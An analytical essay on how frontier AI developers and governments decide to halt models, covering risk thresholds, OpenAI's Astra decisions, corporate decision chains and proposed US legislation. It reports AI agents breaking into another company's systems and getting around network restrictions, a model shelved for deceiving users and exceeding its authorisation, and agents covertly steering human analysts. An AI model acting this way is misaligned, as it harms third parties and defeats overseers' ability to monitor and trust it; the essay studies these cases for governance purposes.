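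A risk threshold directly limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For American airliners, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is similar. Either the developer or a regulator estimates the risk, using historical data, models of how an attack would unfold, or expert judgement.

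Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to want such thresholds. The thresholds connect a company's decisions to what society cares about and help it divide its safety spending consistently between dangers. They make it more likely that someone acts on a risk estimate, and they don't lock in safety measures that may turn out to be wrong. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for managers who want to release a model to talk themselves into accepting more risk.

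A major argument against setting the halt threshold as a limit on estimated risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because a general-purpose model has so many good and bad uses. Someone must also decide how much danger a given benefit justifies. A company that has to stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

That last point weakens the argument about managers, because the same wishful thinking can bias the estimate instead of the limit. Aviation regulators can check a manufacturer's estimate against a long record of flights. There is no such record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so it is hard to show that an estimate is too low.

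Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the ways a model could lead to harm, work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that level the trigger. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit.

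An incident trigger is something that has already happened, such as a death, a break-in or a working bypass. The developer may detect it, or a victim or outside researcher may report it. Amazon's report on Fable 5 served as a trigger, though no rule had designated it as one beforehand. So did an episode at OpenAI in which agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

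Halting after an incident requires no forecast, and incidents can reveal dangers that the tests missed. But they come late, which makes them useless as the only trigger when the potential harm is large enough. Someone also has to notice and report them. If every report triggers an automatic halt, a developer has a reason to look less hard for incidents or to classify a break-in as a minor fault. An incident rule therefore works best with outside reporting and a fixed severity scale, like the one Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the Fable dispute.

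### Twelve successes in eighty attempts

Suppose a company's policy requires a halt if a model reaches a 20 percent success rate on some dangerous task. Testers run the task 80 times, and the model succeeds 12 times, or 15 percent. That score is below the threshold, but 80 attempts are only a sample, and the model's true success rate could still be above it. A model with a true success rate of 22 percent would score below 20 percent on such a test nearly three times in ten.

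Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A common one for success rates is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 80 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 9 to 24 percent. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

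The policy's phrase "a 20 percent success rate" can reasonably be read in three ways, and they lead to opposite decisions. A rule based on the observed rate (the point estimate) clears the model because 15 percent is below 20. A rule based on the upper end of the interval halts it because a true rate of 24 percent is still plausible. A company could even insist on proof of danger and halt only if the lower end exceeded 20 percent, which would require the model to succeed at least 24 times out of 80. During a dispute, each side will choose the reading it prefers.

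More attempts narrow the interval. The table shows what would happen if the model went on succeeding 15 percent of the time.

| Attempts | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Rule on the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 8.8% to 24.4% | halt |
| 160 | 24 | 10.3% to 21.3% | halt |
| 260 | 39 | 11.2% to 19.8% | clear |
| 400 | 60 | 11.8% to 18.8% | clear |

If the success rate stays at 15 percent, the upper end drops below 20 percent at roughly 250 attempts, about three times the original number. The rate may not stay there, and the purpose of further attempts is to find out. If the true rate is 22 percent, they will tend to show that instead.

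The upper-end rule causes needless halts when the test is small. With 80 attempts, it clears only models that succeed eight times or fewer, so a model with a true rate of 10 percent, half the limit, would be halted about two times in five. The developer can reduce that risk by running more attempts, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the party best able to remove it. The point-estimate rule instead gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to run fewer attempts, because a short test is more likely to pass the model by chance.

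A model with a true rate of 25 percent passes the point-estimate test about one time in eight, but if the company may run the test five times and report the best result, the model passes nearly half the time. A protocol must therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count every run.

The protocol must also define what counts as a success. One measure in SRE-Bench, a cyber test in the OpenAI system card, counts a task as solved if any of four attempts works. If our model had an independent 15 percent chance on each attempt, it would solve the task 48 percent of the time by this measure. That may be the more relevant figure if an attacker can try again, but it isn't comparable to a limit meant for single attempts. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. We learn less from ten attempts at each of eight tasks than from one attempt at each of 80 different tasks, because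 the model may succeed at the same few tasks every time.

Tests of dangerous abilities often involve far fewer than 80 attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets in a test of protective software. If those targets were a random sample of similar software, the Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 27 to 65 percent.

A usable clause for the example might require a halt if, over 260 attempts at separate tasks, the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate per attempt reaches 20 percent. It would also require testers to use a version of the model trained not to refuse. This is clumsier than "a 20 percent success rate", but two people who disagree about the model could apply it and get the same answer.

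### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply a vaguer threshold in the summer of 2026. Its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of cyber ability by two conditions, neither of which contains a number. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Hardened systems have strong modern defences.

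On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that view the night before, after a few days of test results. "Cannot rule out" works like a threshold applied to the upper end of an interval, and OpenAI acted on it without waiting for a final finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. The halt was partial, since work that met the controls continued.

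By then OpenAI had paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. The company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August under new security requirements. An incident trigger and a capability trigger were therefore active in the same weeks, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay each caused.

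On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. The most persuasive evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised only for safety, without hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take control of a hardened operating system.

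An outside laboratory, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

It is a matter of judgement whether one browser, one operating system and a number of lesser targets amount to "many hardened systems". OpenAI deserves some credit for deciding that they do, despite having a commercial reason to decide otherwise. This room for judgement is a problem for a protocol, because a less careful company could have applied the same sentence to Irregular's results and cleared the model.

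The biology tests in the same system card are easier to check. OpenAI set numerical thresholds on four tests for High, the lower of its two danger levels. Astra exceeded three of them, and the company treated it as High as a precaution. For Critical, OpenAI used four other tests, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. One of these tested whether it could predict which animal cells a bat coronavirus can enter. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls that threshold preliminary and based it partly on a survey of 14 experts, but the gap is so wide that a modest error in the threshold would not have changed the result.

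Reaching Critical did not stop Astra's release. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards at that level, for both internal and public use, and the company began releasing the model with them in place on 3 September. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitors were meant to catch what the model did not refuse. OpenAI then applied another standard that has no numerical threshold, judging that together these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

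The company also restricted who could use the abilities that had crossed the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend software against attack. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. After a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for launch.

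## Naming who decides inside the company

OpenAI's rules define "leadership" as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates, and one of them had to approve the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The test results informed that decision but couldn't settle it, because someone still had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Developers differ in who makes that judgement and who may overrule it, and some have published very little about either.

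### OpenAI's chain of decision

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether to deploy a model. Staff report on what the model can do and, if it may be dangerous, on its safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI managers from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk.

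The group depends heavily on the chief executive, whom it advises. He appoints its chair and members, who serve for one year and need his approval to stay longer. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so can settle a split among the members. The chief executive can also act without hearing from the group, because the group has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. However, the group makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. It also approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm.

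The board sits above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand reports. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. In October 2025, a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave the committee a power of its own. According to Stokel-Walker, it can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's thresholds. The committee can therefore act on a danger nobody foresaw when the company wrote the thresholds, without having to show that staff misapplied them.

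If the Safety Advisory Group advises against a launch, the appendix doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee before going ahead, or to wait for its answer. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, so the committee can find out by asking. By then the model may be public. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, once it has published them.

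OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, leaves this chain unchanged. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and European law, and it refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who approves a deployment. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the 2025 framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It also brings in a second board. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which supplies the company's models in the European Union, oversee the models' risks "for EU purposes". The document doesn't specify whether those directors could keep a model out of Europe after Altman had approved it.

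The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the same advisory group. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level. It also says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But the rewrite came in the same weeks as the decisions about Astra, so the chief executive had the final say on the rules and the model at the same time.

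OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, with oversight from the committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope, so "may" could mean that OpenAI has made this step optional, or it could be loose drafting in a blog post. OpenAI would need to clarify this in the rewritten framework.

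OpenAI also lets people well below the chief executive stop some work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for alerts from the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. If an alert suggests that a model has probably broken an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity even if they are still unsure, and they don't have to persuade an executive first.

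The rule is demanding in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a September incident in which an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The reviewers may have had a good reason for the delay, but a rule that gives three teams a shared duty to stop a run would be stronger if it named one person on each shift who must do it.

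### Anthropic's trust and the other developers

Anthropic splits authority between the people who run the company and a trust that chooses most of its directors. Under the May 2025 version of its safety policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, jointly decided whether to deploy a model. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The board had to approve changes to the policy, a stricter rule than OpenAI's. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since.

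Stokel-Walker describes the upper levels of Anthropic's structure, drawing on the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. The Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Changing these arrangements would require several parties to agree.

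The trustees' power over any particular model is therefore indirect. If they thought an upcoming release was reckless, they could try to persuade the four directors they had appointed, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and instruct Amodei to stop. That might take days or weeks, but the company can release a model in minutes. The trust is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who repeatedly ignores the safety policy than to stopping an imminent launch.

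It is also unclear whether release decisions have to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for this in the prospectus. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which may have brought in people committed to the company's mission or people reluctant to oppose its founders. The founders' majority also prevents outside investors from forcing either a rushed release or a delay.

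The other large developers' policies, at least in their 2025 versions, were less exact about who decides. Microsoft's policy gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who would act on a written recommendation. Meta's gave it to a team of senior leaders. Google DeepMind's listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous capability, without specifying which of them had to agree. xAI planned to give each risk an "owner" responsible for reducing it, but that doesn't by itself settle who may stop a release.

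The table compares the chains. Boards can normally overrule a company's managers, so the fourth column lists only arrangements designed with the company's mission or safety in mind.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | If they disagree | Decision on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Chief executive prevails unless the board or committee steps in | GPT-6 Astra released, September 2026; GPT-6.1 Astra held back the same month, decider unclear |
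| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | Indirectly, the Trust, through four of seven directors | Unclear | Amodei postponed pretraining of the next flagship, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | One or more internal councils (2025 policy) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates (2025 policy) | Unclear | Executive officers prevail | Unclear |
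| Meta | Research and product teams | Senior leadership team (2025 policy) | Unclear | Leadership team prevails | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk owners (2025 policy) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Independent graders have had trouble finding out who makes decisions inside AI companies, as the Future of Life Institute did with Google DeepMind. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this information is generally hard to get because AI companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. A grade for decision-making therefore partly measures how much a company discloses. A developer can score badly because it keeps a good procedure private, or score well on a well-written policy that its executives ignore.

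### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders can learn more about a company's decision-making chain when it leads to a costly refusal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports such a case. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had designed the model to do more complex work with less human help, and had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

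In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. These faults are serious in a model promoted as able to work for longer without supervision.

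Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Journal didn't identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without knowing the tests, the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI would have to hold back a later model with the same results. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which suggests the decision rested more on judgement than on a fixed limit.

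The 2025 framework sets no numerical limit on deception. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Deception matters mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards against a disobedient model may not be working. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed either a review under the framework or a separate standard that OpenAI applies to its products.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but under the framework it belonged to Altman or his delegate. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release and Altman agreed, managers may have withdrawn the model before it reached the group, or the Safety and Security Committee may have intervened. The halt would show that someone can stop Altman only if he had opposed it. If he followed his staff's advice, they may have persuaded him, or he may already have been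 inclined to be careful.

The episode still matters, because OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, and Free Press Journal called it a rare case of a major company shelving a model on safety grounds. But caution was unusually easy to defend at the time, because Altman had endorsed calls to slow down earlier that month and the company was under scrutiny for the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The decision may also be temporary, since OpenAI's November post cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

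### Advisers without a veto, directors with two seats

A chief executive is responsible for revenue, launch dates and relations with investors as well as for safety. Even one who weighs these honestly may lean towards release, because a missed launch date is visible at once, unlike a small added risk of disaster. Advisers are supposed to correct for that, but they will do it less well if the chief executive appoints them, reviews their terms every year and can act before they have finished. One remedy would be to have the Safety and Security Committee appoint the advisory group's chair, and to require the committee's consent before the chief executive can remove that person.

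Relying on one person is also a problem when that person cannot be reached. During the Fable 5 dispute, officials waited more than an hour for Amodei. OpenAI's rules allow for a delegate, but this solves the problem only if the company has chosen the delegate in advance and everyone knows who it is.

The committee above OpenAI's chief executive has a different weakness. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company and can appoint or remove all its directors. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill's view that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A director could approve a launch plan on the company's board and then have to review that same decision for safety as a member of the Foundation's board.

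OpenAI has taken some steps against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. If he serves on the committee, it has at least one member who can see the company's plans without having voted for them. But the Foundation still owns 26 percent of the company, so a halt that lowers the company's value also reduces the money the Foundation has for charitable work.

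Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from intervening. The best-documented decisions at OpenAI in 2026, to release GPT-6 Astra and to hold back its successor, don't show whether the committee would use its power against a determined chief executive. Even an unused power may make an executive more careful if they expect to be overruled. But outsiders would also see no interventions if the committee were too deferential to act.

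### When AI agents prepare the decision

All these chains assume that the person who signs has made up their own mind. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, question that assumption. They use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. The agents first take over the work itself, such as writing code, then check that work, and finally make the decisions. These include what to research and whether to authorise steps that are hard to undo, such as an expensive training run, a deployment, or reduced monitoring of the agents.

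Pistillo and colleagues claim in their executive summary that companies are increasingly handing deployment decisions to agents, but the evidence in the body of their paper is weaker. There, they find that people still make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop, and that this part of the handoff is the least advanced. Companies have handed over much more of the checking of work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. Agents also help to summarise and analyse the results of safety tests. An executive may therefore make the final decision alone while relying on evidence that AI systems have selected and described.

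An experiment that three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, published in October 2026 gives some idea of how much this could matter. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to study a fictional advice programme for farmers and recommend whether to expand or end it.

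Each analyst had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One choice, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. A coin toss determined which option the AI agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know that it had a preference. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

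The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent, because the coin would have matched the analyst's own choice half the time. So about 50 of every 100 choices would have gone against the agent, but only 14 did. If the agent drove nobody away from its own side, it changed 36 of those 50 choices, or nearly three-quarters. The effect was almost as large among analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent of those where it agreed.

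Most of the analysts didn't notice the agent's influence, or at least didn't mention it. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent used an argument the agent had made, but only 15 percent credited the agent. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest. Asking an executive whether an AI system influenced a decision is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

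There are several reasons not to apply the 86 percent directly to a deployment decision. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered only one task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agents up to favour one side. The Insider reports that the researchers themselves say they strengthened the agents' preferences on purpose. Because both options were reasonable, an analyst who gave way lost little. A safety committee arguing over a dangerous model has more at stake, and its members can challenge one another. Agents may also improve the work. Only three of the 50 analysts who used one made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone, though Mediafax reports that those who worked alone had less experience.

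The agent seemed to have less influence on the final recommendation than on the choices of method. When it favoured applying the programme to all farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended that, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the other approach. Among 50 people, that gap could be chance. The researchers explained that the recommendation was more closely tied to the numerical results and to a threshold of effectiveness set for the programme. That supports fixing an AI protocol's thresholds in advance, though those results depend on choices of method, where the agent had the most influence.

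Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which. Pistillo and colleagues also propose testing the approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Approvers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally perform, which would make a poor score more worrying.

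As a simpler precaution, a developer could have each member of the advisory group read the raw test results and write down a provisional view before seeing any recommendation from an AI agent. The Anthropic experiment suggests this would not be enough on its own, since many analysts with a stated view still gave it up. But it would leave a record of who changed position and after which argument, and the committee could ask about that later.

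### The case for a single accountable executive

OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision without arguing for it, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. A release decision depends on more than how dangerous the model is. A hospital may need the model to find flaws in its own software, a delay may leave customers with a less careful competitor's product, and sales pay for safety research. A safety group doesn't have the information to weigh all that, and it isn't the group's job. If the group had a veto, it could also block a model by never finishing its review, which is presumably why the framework rules out a "filibuster".

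A single decider can also act faster. The framework has a fast track for sudden dangers, in which the advisory group's chair works directly with the chief executive. A committee that needs a quorum and an agenda would have struggled to meet the ninety-minute deadline that Anthropic faced in June. Responsibility is clearer with one decider too. If a committee votes five to four for a release that goes wrong, each member can blame the others or the procedure, whereas a board knows whom to dismiss if the chief executive signed the approval.

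The argument from responsibility holds only if people can find out who decided and on what advice. OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise doesn't cover models it shelves, and for GPT-6.1 Astra it is unclear even who decided. A company could fix this with little effort by publishing, for each decision to release or hold back a frontier model, the signer's name, the date, the advisory group's recommendation, and whether the signer followed it. It could keep technical details confidential where they would help an attacker.

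The need for speed is a much stronger reason to allow quick halts than quick launches. Most launches can wait three days, but a model that is attacking someone else's network may do serious damage in three hours. A company can therefore make one person responsible for approvals and still let several people order short halts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already allows this for training runs and tests. If OpenAI extended the idea to releases, the head of safety could suspend a launch for, say, five days while the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the evidence. Some suspensions would be mistaken, and each of those would cost the company a few days of sales.

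## Naming who decides outside the company

A head of safety who suspends a launch still works for the company, and the committee that reviews her decision belongs to the company or its parent. If a government thinks they are all wrong, it needs its own power to intervene. The US government had no power designed for this when it objected to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls. American legislators, Anthropic and a group of academics have proposed alternatives, and the European Union already has such a power. The designs differ in what someone must show to obtain a halt, who orders it, how long it lasts and how the company can challenge it.

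### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back. The House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's bill record, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action as of 9 September.

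Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development, release and internal use, and it applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

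- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill quantifies the harm but not its probability. A "material" risk of 50 deaths might mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so a Secretary could interpret the word to justify either acting or waiting.

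The bill does more to address the baseline, which the two sides disputed in June. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from sources other than AI models of this general kind. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that rival models could find the same software flaws, so this exclusion wouldn't have helped it. But the bill counts help with weapons only if that help isn't "publicly available", and the company might still have argued that help from a rival's public model is. A court would have to reconcile that phrase with the exclusion.

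The Secretary alone decides. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he appoints, but he doesn't need that official's agreement. If he has published methods for judging such risks, he must apply them in a written technical assessment before he makes a formal finding. Section 8 doesn't require him to publish any, so he can avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for answering, so he can leave a referral unanswered if he disagrees with the verifier or would rather not decide. He may also act without a referral.

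### How long an order lasts

The bill lets the Secretary issue two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of danger, but the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force.

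Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the company turns its model off. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and it asks on 2 March. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 1 April. At the hearing, he has to give the company all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If he rules against the company on 1 April, the provisional order expires on 8 April unless he has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 8 April would run for 90 days, until 7 July. He could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding based on the facts each time.

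If he never rules on the company's request, he can't issue a final order, and the provisional order expires on 15 April, 45 days after it began. He can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Delay therefore hurts the government here, whereas in June it hurt only Anthropic.

The company's access to a court is much more limited. Before a final order is issued, judges may review a provisional one only to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days. The court can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which judges mostly ask whether the official reasoned properly from the evidence. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

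In the example, the model would be off for 38 days before a judge could consider whether the danger was real. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any court looked at the evidence. Some delay makes sense because an emergency power does little good if a judge can suspend it within an hour. But the Secretary may have picked the hearing officer, and the Secretary makes the final determination on his own order. A review by someone outside the department within, say, ten days would protect the company better and still keep the model off in the meantime.

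The bill would still have improved on what happened in June. It would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", set out the conditions for lifting the order and describe any repair that would be enough. He could have restricted only certain uses, such as security work, without basing the restriction on nationality. He would also have needed grounds for expecting more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Amazon's report described several software flaws and one demonstration attack, which would have been weak grounds for expecting that much harm unless officials knew more.

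Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask the court to declare any other order on that ground unenforceable. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) limits this exclusivity to restrictions on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", so an official who objected to a model because Chinese spies might be using it could argue that the clause doesn't apply and turn to export controls again. The company would then have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

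### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic has published one proposal for a decision-maker outside the company and privately circulated another. In June 2026, the week it released Fable 5, it published *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulating the most capable models. The framework is addressed mainly to the US federal government and concedes that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "is young". In an accompanying essay, Amodei recommended regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

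The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises both documents. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine their models, and a rating and assignment system would stop a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Amodei wanted tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

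On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's account of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

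The October draft differs from the June framework on important points, although a company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The agency that could block a model under the June framework would have to persuade a judge under the draft. The draft also seems to drop the system for assigning evaluators. Shakeel Hashim wrote in the newsletter Transformer that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators and let them certify themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

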